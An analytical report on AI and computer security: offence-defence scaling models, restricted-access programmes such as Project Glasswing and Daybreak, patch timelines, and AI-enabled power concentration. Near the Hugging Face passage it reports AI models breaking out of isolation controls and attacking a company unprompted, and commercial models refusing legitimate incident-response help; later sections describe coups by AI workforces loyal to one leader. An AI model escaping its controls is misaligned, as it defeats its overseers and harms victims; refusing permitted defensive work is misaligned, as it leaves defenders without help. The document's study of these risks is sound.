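These protections do little against a poison or a germ that doesn't spread from person to person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and adds that AI may increase it. Cleaner air and alerts can reduce that advantage for contagious airborne diseases, which are also the most likely to turn one attack into a global catastrophe.

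### What happens when both sides invest more

In software, AI helps attackers and defenders search for the same flaws, but the two effects need not cancel out, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* The offence-defence balance is often described as a fixed ratio, so that if three dollars of attack overcome one dollar of defence, six dollars will overcome two. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead allow the ratio to change as both sides spend more.

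A wall along half a border achieves little, because an attacker can go around it. Extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but makes the wall far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited this gap when it invaded in 1940.

Their model of software works in a similar way. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them, and the defender finds *D* and repairs them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, which are called zero-days. If both search at random, the expected number of zero-days is:

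*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

This is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws found by each side | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools for both sides help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and help the defender after that. The two sides mostly find different flaws at low effort, but at high effort the defender has found nearly all of them, so the attacker knows of few that the defender doesn't. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

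The turning point comes too early in one respect, because an attacker may need only one flaw to break in. Even if each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker can still expect to have about one zero-day, a flaw the defender missed. The defender therefore needs a nearly complete search, or further barriers behind the first.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumes that the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other finds. They suggest that highly optimised tools might find many of the same flaws, which would favour the defender. If two identical tools always found the same flaws, the attacker would find only flaws the defender had already repaired. That is a good reason to give defenders the tools that attackers are likely to have.

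Another assumption is that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but real programs keep changing, and repairs sometimes introduce flaws. AI may also lead companies to write far more software, which would give them more to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) adds a complication with a model in which attackers can also weaken the defender's AI, for example by misleading it. The model compares how much an extra unit of AI helps each side:

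*R* = (harm from one more unit of offensive AI) / (harm prevented by one more unit of defensive AI)

Attackers have the advantage when *R* is above 1. If the defender has no AI, the attacker has no defensive AI to weaken, and *R* depends only on how much AI directly improves attacks and defences. If the defender uses AI, the attacker's investment both improves the attacks and weakens the defence. The weakening grows in proportion to the amount of defensive AI, so a company that replaces its other protections with an AI monitor may be giving attackers a more valuable target.

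The pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe doesn't apply to every weapon. They think it might hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. This matters for d/acc because investing in defence in every area will not make it easy in all of them.

### Repairing software before release

A software maker also has the advantage of searching for flaws before attackers can. It has the source code and can run a flaw-finding tool on every change before any customer installs the program. An attacker with an equally good tool then finds only what the maker missed or chose not to repair. Google has already used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the flaw was repaired before the affected version was released.

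In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that defenders will eventually have a strong advantage in computer security if good tools for finding flaws are openly available. He also counts on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. He admits that a superhuman flaw-finder would do great damage at first if only attackers had it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview to try to avoid that situation.

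He makes two exceptions. Some flaws exist because people have not worked out exactly what they want a program to do, and a proof that the program matches its description won't reveal a mistake in the description. Companies may also spend the savings from AI on more features for unimportant software instead of on security. He thinks neither need apply to the systems that keep people alive, because those systems can justify the effort. But his evidence for the long-run trend is weak. It includes a chart of falling error rates that he got from an AI research tool, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts.

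### Why old systems break the argument

A repaired program protects only the people who install it. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that the debate about AI and computer security has focused too much on companies such as Google, which can use new defences quickly. Most firms are slower. According to British government figures they cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

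The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows the harm such delays can cause. Microsoft had released a repair for the flaw about two months earlier, but WannaCry still spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, locked their files and caused more than $4 billion in losses.

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, failed in a more ordinary way. On 6 March 2017, the maintainers of a program it used announced a serious flaw. Equifax staff began installing the fix at once and within days thought they had finished, but they had missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed them and shut the application down 76 days later. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic updates and an accurate list of the company's equipment, but Equifax had put neither in place before the attack.

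Murphy and Stone argue that this kind of neglect used to be a tolerable risk because skilled attackers were scarce, and a badly defended firm could hope that nobody would attack it. AI lowers the cost of each extra attack, which makes small firms worth attacking. It can also help attackers turn the public description of a flaw into a working attack. Publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw is, so finding flaws faster can leave firms that are slow to install repairs worse off.

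The many-actors formula needs a separate *s*, the share of attempts that get past the defences, for each kind of target. It may be very low for a modern phone that updates itself overnight, and high for a hospital scanner whose operating system is no longer supported. A better tool for finding flaws will not help the hospital if nobody can write or install the repair. The hospital would do better to disconnect the scanner from the internet or replace it.

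### Protection in many hands

Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution and Gabriella Blum, a law professor at Harvard, foresaw much of this problem in *The Future of Violence* (2015). They argue that computer networks, biotechnology and drones let individuals threaten people far away, which once took an army or at least physical presence. They give the example of a man in California who took over strangers' computers and blackmailed the women and girls who used them. They describe a world in which everyone can threaten everyone else and can also help defend them.

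Wittes and Blum think governments still have a role in security but can no longer provide it alone, and must work with the private companies whose services attackers use, such as internet firms. They also reject the idea that any gain in security requires an equal loss of liberty. A person who is afraid of blackmail every time she opens her laptop is not very free, even if no official is watching her.

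Buterin is more suspicious of such companies. In *My techno-optimism*, he warns that whoever runs a central point in a network can use it to gather information or exclude people. He prefers tools that people control themselves, such as an AI that runs on a person's own phone and warns about scams. Such tools avoid the central point, but they give less protection to people who never install them, whereas a filter run by a large email provider protects millions of people who have never heard of it.

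Nielsen doubts that open tools spread power as widely as Buterin hopes. Anyone may alter an open-source browser, but only a tiny fraction of people have the skill and time to do so, and everyone else still depends on the toolmakers. For ordinary users, being able to switch toolmakers is probably a more realistic protection than the right to rewrite the tool.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

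In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for making society resilient, meaning better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, rather than trying to stop powerful AI from spreading. Like Toner, they doubt that anyone could enforce nonproliferation for long, and they add that it would create single points of failure. If a whole country relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one could affect thousands of services at once.

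Much of the argument concerns where to put the defences. A model asked for a persuasive email often can't tell whether it is for an advertisement or a fraud, and refusing all such requests would stop a great deal of legitimate work. An email filter has more information, since it can detect that the same message went to ten thousand strangers with a link to a fake bank website. Browsers can block the site, and banks can delay an unusual payment. The effects of these layers multiply, much as those of the defences against disease do. If each of three layers stopped 80 per cent of the frauds that reached it, fewer than 1 in 100 would succeed.

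Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for harms that happen often and do limited damage each time, because banks and governments can learn from each fraud and adjust. After an engineered pandemic, a society may not get a second chance. They also expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. AISI found that AI models' hacking ability has recently doubled within months, which makes that expectation less reliable for computer security. However, a model's ability in a test can grow much faster than criminals' use of the model.

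### Does every weapon need its own defence?

A defender who prepares for Sotos's million possible attacks one at a time will never finish, so an attacker can choose one that nobody has prepared for.

A partial answer is to use defences that work against whole classes of attack. An air filter removes particles whether they carry influenza or a new pathogen. Some programming languages prevent a family of memory errors that attackers often exploit. Stockpiled food and local power sources help people survive a war, a cyberattack or a flood. Buterin calls this approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves.

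Broad defences can also help without covering every method of attack, because attackers can't always switch to an undefended one. A blackmailer who can exploit old software won't necessarily know how to make a pathogen. If the easy methods are well defended and the others still take rare skills, *n* falls for those others. AI weakens this protection to the extent that it supplies those skills.

None of these answers deals with what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He thinks d/acc makes good sense if no such recipes exist. If they do, he sees no sensible policy except to avoid discovering them, and d/acc includes no way to do that. He is right about this limit, because although Buterin wants to build a world less vulnerable than the one Bostrom describes, he can't promise that a defence exists against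 every possible weapon.

### Can defences arrive in time?

Buterin says the most compelling objection he has received is that there may be too little time to put protections in place. People could build safer software and buildings with cleaner air if they had half a century to prepare, but if AI systems more capable than people arrive in a few years, the air filters may not be installed yet.

Buterin's main reply to the *AI 2027* scenario is that AI speeds up defence too. In the scenario, a leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same, yet even the pessimistic version includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in people's buildings. He adds that defences need not guarantee victory, because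 a good chance that an attack will partly fail may deter an AI that could lose an already powerful position.

The reply works against a scenario in which only the attacker speeds up. It is weaker if AI improves at writing attacks faster than builders improve at installing ventilation. If owners refit 5 per cent of buildings a year, 15 per cent will have cleaner air after three years. If cleaner air halves transmission in those buildings, and infections are spread evenly among all buildings, total infections fall by only 7.5 per cent. Software repairs can spread much faster, but old web applications that nobody remembers still go unrepaired.

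Buterin's argument also depends on several defenders staying close to the leader. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that if all AI systems grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the others stays constant. If growth speeds up as systems become more capable, a small lead widens, and one sudden breakthrough might put the leader out of reach. Nielsen expects something like this, because information industries often end up with one or two winners. In that case, people could not rely on the second-strongest AI to protect them.

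Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. He thinks slowing down superhuman AI would be good if it could be done well, and he would keep the option of temporarily cutting the world's AI computing power in an emergency. The extra time would help only if people used it to install defences.

### Who pays for everyone's protection?

A shop that cleans its air also protects its customers' families, even if they never visit. The shop bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it will probably spend less than would be best for society. Economists call such benefits public goods when it's hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Nielsen notes that safety has often been undersupplied for this reason and that d/acc lacks an account of how to make it more profitable. He points out that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the vaccines' value to society, and suggests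 that the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

Some defences can pay for themselves. Buterin's essay inspired Entrepreneur First, a British firm that helps people start technology companies, to create a programme for defensive start-ups, with an option to invest $250,000 in each participant's company. This approach may work for a fraud detector that banks will buy, but it won't work as well for a vaccine design that anyone may copy. Buterin accepts that avoiding central control often removes the usual way of making money.

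He has long promoted quadratic funding as a remedy. A sponsor provides a pool of money and divides it so that projects with many supporters get more than projects with a few rich ones. In the basic formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If a hundred people give one dollar each, the project gets (100 × √1)², or $10,000. If one person gives $100, the project gets (√100)², or $100, so the sponsor adds nothing. When the pool is too small to cover these amounts, the sponsor scales the payments down.

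Buterin reports in *d/acc* that such schemes can become popularity contests. People support applications they can see and overlook the obscure software those applications depend on. His newer scheme, "deep funding", asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models answer the questions the jurors have no time for, and the scheme gives most weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers. This might get money to a neglected programmer whose work is used in many products. But somebody still has to provide the money, and the scheme does not make hospitals install the programmer's repairs.

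Buterin has a better idea for the hospital, which is to make the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Owners would then have a reason to secure their equipment without anyone having to tell them exactly how. Liability would also apply to organisations that no donor would think of supporting. But a small water company can't pay for a catastrophe and might go bankrupt, so the threat of a lawsuit may not change its behaviour much. It would probably need compulsory insurance or public money for repairs.

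These remedies need a state because they rely on courts, taxes or building rules. They are still compatible with d/acc, which aims for protection that does not depend on an authority deciding whom to protect. A government that pays for filters in every school has much less power over the people inside than one that decides each day which schools may open. But a poor town's protection still depends on whether someone with a budget thinks it is worth the money.

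## Giving chosen defenders a head start

In 2026, two AI companies used restricted access to give the people who maintain important software a head start. Anthropic began with a short list of organisations and later extended it, while OpenAI set up tiers of access that defenders can apply for. Both companies still hold the capabilities and can end anyone's access.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in early April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had found thousands of zero-days by then, and it is good at finding flaws because it is good at understanding and changing complex programs. If that explanation is right, any developer that builds a good enough programming model will also have a good hacking model, even if it didn't intend to build one.

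The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits towards these charges and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits pay for using the model to search for security flaws, but volunteer maintainers can't use them to hire someone to deal with the flaws it finds.

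On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group covers power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many of its members maintain software that other organisations rely on. Each organisation must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets the model. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

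That is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, because one fix from a large software maker can protect every customer that installs it. But it also puts a water company that serves a single town among the last to get the tool. Anthropic itself doesn't think the list is long enough. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and the list's roughly 200 organisations are at most one in a thousand of those.

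Anthropic says it can't yet offer these abilities to everyone because neither it nor, as far as it knows, any other developer has safeguards that are strong and precise enough. A request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person asking wants to repair the program or break into it. In the meantime, the company sells Claude Security, which uses its public models to search code and suggest repairs. The US government can also end a partner's access, as in June, when it directed Anthropic to suspend all access to two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

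### Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, began in May 2026 and admits far more people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, offers general models without the usual filters on hacking requests, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious programs. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for hacking, for people with permission to test a system by attacking it.

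The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports that OpenAI showed how the tiers differ using an earlier set of models. When a user asked for a working attack on a known flaw, the public model refused. The middle-tier model wrote and documented the attack. The most permissive model also ran the attack against a test server and took over the machine.

OpenAI has measured how often its models respond to advanced requests of this kind, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login:

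| Access | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red, earlier model | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red, from August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

For these requests, approval for Blue makes almost no difference. OpenAI chose them to test the kind of help that Red is meant to give, so the result doesn't show that Blue refuses 98 per cent of a defender's work. But defenders sometimes need that help, because the surest way to find out whether a flaw is dangerous is to try to exploit it.

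In return for access, users verify their identity, accept monitoring, keep to approved uses and sign legal statements about what they'll do. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. In November, OpenAI began offering a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) says this model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

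By early September, Daybreak had 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces", according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That looks like ten times as many as Glasswing has, although one organisation may have several workspaces. OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. Water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers come first, starting in the United States.

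The training may matter as much as the subsidy, because a water company without a programmer can't do much with a list of flaws in its control software. OpenAI is therefore running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an American organisation that gives thousands of public bodies warnings and help during attacks. More than 35 products and services from security companies include Daybreak's models, so customers can benefit without applying to OpenAI.

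On 21 October, OpenAI published proposals for governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants governments to require AI developers, companies that host models or build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to help modernise defences and deal with old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance.

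These duties would apply where early access for approved users does nothing, such as when the owner of an old system doesn't install a repair. They would also bind companies that host open-weight models, including some of OpenAI's competitors. But an attacker who runs a downloaded model on his own computer would ignore them.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

A head start protects people only if somebody repairs the flaws and the owners of the affected systems install the repairs. OpenAI accepts that reports of flaws do not protect anyone on their own. The companies have nevertheless published more about what their models found than about what anyone repaired:

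| Work | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, by June 2026 | Over 10,000 serious flaws | No figure in Anthropic's June announcement |
| Mozilla, using Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser | 271 flaws | 271 |
| OpenAI's review of 65 open-source projects | 1,885 possible flaws | 458 repairs accepted |
| OpenAI, using GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | At least 81 flaws | All, reportedly |
| OpenAI, using GPT-6 Cyber on the core of Linux | 948 flaws or possible flaws | All, reportedly |

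The Mozilla figures come from Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), and those for the 65 projects from OpenAI's *Daybreak*. In the 65 projects, OpenAI and its partners wrote 661 repairs for the 1,885 findings, and the maintainers accepted 458 of these repairs, about one for every four findings. Some findings were probably mistakes or duplicates, and one repair can fix several flaws, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of the real flaws remain. It does suggest that flaws are being found much faster than they are being repaired.

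The Vanguard USA quotes two outlets whose accounts of the Linux work conflict. One says the model developed attacks for 948 flaws, and the other says it prepared repairs for 948 potential issues. If the second is right, some of the 948 may not have been flaws. The search reportedly cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per item. That is cheap for a company or a government, and might be cheap for a criminal group once it has a similar model.

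Firefox and Linux also have many experienced programmers, so their experience is weak evidence of how a small project that a few people maintain in their spare time would fare. These maintainers were already struggling before Glasswing began. In March 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, paused its scheme for widely used internet software because reports were arriving faster than maintainers could act on them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026), some of the reports maintainers must sort through describe flaws that an AI model made up.

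Anthropic agrees that the slow part is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, and says it will shift its support towards that work. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write repairs and check new code before release. OpenAI pays specialists at the security firm Trail of Bits and elsewhere to check findings and test repairs before a maintainer sees them. This is probably the most useful thing either company does for small projects, because a maintainer with one free evening has time to approve a tested repair but not to investigate fifty unchecked reports.

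### How soon attackers catch up

The Five Eyes agencies warned on 22 June 2026 that models capable of serious hacking were only months away from being widely available, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. Anthropic had said on 2 June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. That range runs from December 2026 to June 2027, which is 8 to 14 months after the first partners received Mythos Preview.

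Measurements of earlier models suggest a shorter head start. AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability. At that pace, counting from early April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. But these lags were measured on other models, and the joint British and American evaluation found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models on the hardest hacking tasks. The head start may already be over for simple flaws but continue for difficult attacks.

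A competitor caught up much sooner. Within weeks of Glasswing's launch, a source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to The Decoder. A single unnamed source is weak evidence, but AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 also suggested this. Defenders kept their head start because OpenAI restricted its model too. If OpenAI had sold it to everyone without safeguards, Anthropic's caution would have gained defenders only those few weeks. A head start therefore lasts only until any developer releases an equally good model that way.

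The model of falling training costs by Pilz and colleagues helps explain why the lag varies so much from one group to another. Suppose that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every *h* months. If one developer spends *L* dollars on training and another spends *S*, the second reaches that level later by:

*h* × log₂(*L* / *S*) months

The logarithm is the number of times the cost has to halve before the smaller budget is enough. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months, and that the computing chips did per dollar doubled about every two years. Together these trends halve the cost roughly every six and a half months. A developer with half the leader's budget would then be six and a half months behind, and one with a tenth of it about 22 months behind. Language models may improve at a different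 rate, and the formula ignores copying and theft.

On those figures, a criminal gang that trained its own model would be years behind, but it can instead download one from the best-funded developer that publishes its models' parameters. That developer may be a large company with nearly as much computing power as the leader. For most attackers, the measured open-weight lag is therefore a better guide to how far behind they are than their own budget.

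The same fall in costs also helps the leading developers. By the time attackers have something like Mythos Preview, Anthropic and OpenAI should have better models, which defenders with access could use to find flaws that the attackers' models miss. Even if models stop improving much at hacking, a large company can run many more copies than a gang can. Pilz and colleagues warn that this defence works only if the gap between the models is large enough and the technology doesn't favour attackers too strongly. An automatic defence may also need permission to enter private networks and act before a human approves its actions, which creates new dangers.

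Large developers could keep defenders ahead for as long as they choose to share their best models. They would have to share each new generation, since each brings abilities that nobody has prepared for.

### What the time is worth

An illustrative example shows how quickly a head start can run out. Suppose that selected defenders receive a model 150 days before attackers get an equal one. They spend the first 75 days checking the flaws it finds, writing repairs and testing them. That leaves 75 days in which owners can install the repairs. If the share of systems without the repairs halves every 60 days, the share still exposed when attackers catch up is:

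2^(−75/60) ≈ 42%

Saving 30 of the days spent on checking gives owners 105 days, and the exposed share falls to 2^(−105/60), or about 30 per cent. With a lag of *T* days, *v* days of checking and a halving time of *h* days, the share is:

2^(−(*T* − *v*)/*h*)

If checking takes longer than the lag, the repairs arrive too late and every affected system is exposed. The table changes one assumption at a time:

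| Change to the example | Exposed when attackers catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Checking takes 45 days instead of 75 | 30% |
| The lag is four months (120 days) | 59% |
| The lag is seven months (210 days) | 21% |
| The exposed share halves every 40 days instead of 60 | 27% |
| One system in ten never gets the repair | 48% |

Cutting a month from checking helps exactly as much as adding a month to the lag. This is encouraging for defenders, who have some control over how long checking takes but almost none over when a foreign developer publishes a model. Speeding up installation helps slightly more. If nothing were sped up, the lag would have to be about eleven months to bring the exposed share below 5 per cent, which is in the middle of the 8 to 14 months that Anthropic's forecast implies.

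The last row of the table matters most for old equipment. If one system in ten never gets the repair, at least 10 per cent of systems stay exposed, however long the head start lasts.

The example is also too optimistic because attackers who study a published repair may not have to wait for an equal model. Himanshu Anand, a security researcher quoted in The Hacker News, claims that AI can turn a published repair into a working attack in 30 minutes. If so, every system without the repair is at risk from day 75, when the repair is released. An average of about two thirds of systems would be exposed over the next 75 days.

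Anand concludes that the customary policy of giving a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before telling the public is dead. He argues that the delay protects nobody if ten unrelated researchers can find the same flaw within six weeks. That may be true of a popular program that many people are searching for flaws, but a few such cases don't show that most flaws have ten finders. His argument is more convincing about the time after a repair appears. Makers would do well to release repairs that install themselves, because owners may have hours instead of weeks to install them.

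### Who had to wait

All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, which advises governments and companies across the EU, did not have access at launch. Without access, it had to judge a new threat from other people's accounts, and European companies had to hope that American repairs covered the software they use. Anthropic's June expansion reached more than 15 countries. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that OpenAI also reported a partnership with the EU agency in July.

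Governments were not guaranteed a place in either queue, although a US order of 2 June asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable hacking models before release. In April, OpenAI opened its programme to approved American agencies at every level of government. The programme had previously been limited to a select group of partners, Gold (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*.

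Small operators waited longer. The subsidised version of Daybreak for water companies and community banks arrived in September, about five months after the first Glasswing partners started searching their code. On the shorter estimates of the lag, attackers could already have caught up by then. OpenAI's earlier help came only after attacks on American water systems, when it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. It says that teams repaired their systems while the water kept running.

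The delay did less harm than it seems where small operators use the same software as large ones. A town hall that runs Windows benefits from Microsoft's early access. But that access doesn't help with a billing program that a local firm wrote in 2009, or a pump controller connected to the internet with its default password. Someone has to examine the town's own systems to find those problems.

The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for developers, is harder to defend. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the company's systems during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI says nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's responders asked commercial AI models for help responding to the break-in, the models refused,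 so the responders used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Refusals like this happen because a filter that checks only the request can't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Someone investigating a break-in has to show the model the attacker's code and ask what it does or how to reproduce the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and offers Daybreak Blue as the remedy. But a company with an intruder in its network may have only hours to respond, so applying for special access at that point isn't much use.

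The case counts especially against the argument that safeguards favour defenders, because the attacking models were running with reduced safeguards while the models that the responders tried first refused to help. The open-weight model also suited this work because a company can run it on its own machines, so logs that may contain passwords stay inside the company. It is hard to say how much time the responders lost to the refusals, but they would certainly have lost more if no capable open-weight model had existed.

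An AI company could prevent most such failures by approving the security teams of hospitals, utilities and large internet services in advance. For everyone else, it could run an emergency desk that checks a victim's identity within an hour. Some attackers would pose as victims, so the desk might let people use the AI to analyze malicious code but not to write new attacks.

### The dispute over restriction

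The first argument for restricting access is that it limits how many people can misuse a model. As in the formula for many actors, the risk grows roughly in proportion to that number as long as the risk is small. Suppose that each approved organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is 18 per cent with 200 organisations and 86 per cent with 2,000. It would be practically certain with the hundreds of thousands of users that Anthropic thinks will need such tools.

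A stolen account is far less serious than stolen parameters, because the developer can notice that a supposed bank employee is attacking a power station and close the account the same day. Pilz and colleagues describe this kind of access as controlled and reversible, and recommend it for the period between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread. It therefore seems reasonable to approve a fairly large number of users rather than a very short list, if the developer watches the accounts and guards the parameters closely.

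OpenAI used the difference in numbers to criticise its competitor. Its April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, called for "democratizing" defence with AI. That month Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, told Gold that protection should not be reserved for the 50 biggest companies, and that OpenAI didn't think it should be the only one to decide who gets its tools. Anthropic answered that slowing an arms race with hackers requires a slower approach. By the autumn the two companies' policies had become more alike. Anthropic had roughly quadrupled its list, and OpenAI kept its strongest hacking models for the upper tier. OpenAI also still decides who gets into Daybreak.

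Other critics, including Joshua Saxe and Jaya Baloo, who both work in computer security, oppose the restrictions themselves. A common complaint is that attackers don't apply for permission. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers say that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The 2 per cent figure for Blue supports them on advanced work. But the complaint depends on the attackers' models being good enough to do that work, and the evidence so far suggests that they aren't good enough for the hardest attacks.

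Many of the parties to this dispute also have a financial interest in it. Anthropic can charge for a model while advertising it as too powerful for the public. OpenAI gains customers by admitting more defenders. A billion dollars in subsidised access costs it less than a billion dollars in cash would, and gets thousands of organisations used to its products. Security firms need strong models to compete, and early access gives those chosen an advantage over the rest. Independent researchers often earn their living by finding flaws.

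Their arguments may still be right, but this is a reason to give more weight to what they admit against their own interest. Anthropic says its safeguards aren't good enough for it to sell its best model widely. OpenAI concedes that its filters hinder defenders. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which have less at stake, concluded that restricted access may give defenders time, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. They also concluded that long-term security will depend more on building systems that can withstand attacks.

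Both sides could be right about different abilities. If any criminal can download a model that explains malicious code, refusing to explain it to a hospital gains nothing, and the hospital may lose its records. But limiting the ability to break out of a modern browser's defences to a few thousand monitored users still gives defenders more time if no open-weight model can do it yet. A company could therefore drop each restriction once open-weight models have the restricted ability. AISI's regular comparisons of open and closed models already provide part of the evidence it would need.

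## What the few holders could do with their power

Limiting a model such as Claude Mythos Preview to a few thousand monitored users helps protect the public by making it harder for criminals to get. But the company that built the model still has it, and the public has to trust the company with it.

Concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who predicts a catastrophe also has to explain how a holder's influence would become harmful and why corrections would fail. In a democracy, these corrections include elections, court orders, strikes and soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. They work largely because rulers need other people's cooperation, which AI could make unnecessary.

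### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs people to guard the palace, collect taxes and arrest opponents. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, describes political power as a bargain that rests on this need. He points out that states have always used force through soldiers and police, paid with taxes on what other people earn or make. He thinks autonomous machines may soon be able to do the soldiers' work and data centres may bring in the revenue, which would leave most people with little to bargain with.

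In the past, powerful rulers and states still depended on many people. A state with nuclear weapons needs people to guard and launch them, run its tax offices and find dissidents. The super-states in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would have needed millions of workers and soldiers. AI systems could do the office work, and robots might eventually do the guarding.

People could lose influence even if nobody plots to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper, much as some governments with large oil revenues can ignore theirs. A coup would take away people's influence faster and leave one person or a small group in charge.

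### AI workforces loyal to one leader

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how such a coup might happen. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They estimate that an AI company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if such systems use computing power as efficiently as the human brain.

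The first of their three risk factors is a workforce of AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. An official can refuse an illegal order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist. During Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the television employee Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto a live news broadcast with an anti-war sign. The head of the Russian network RT has since said that some of its presenters are not real people, and that their advantages include that nobody will arrest them or search their homes.

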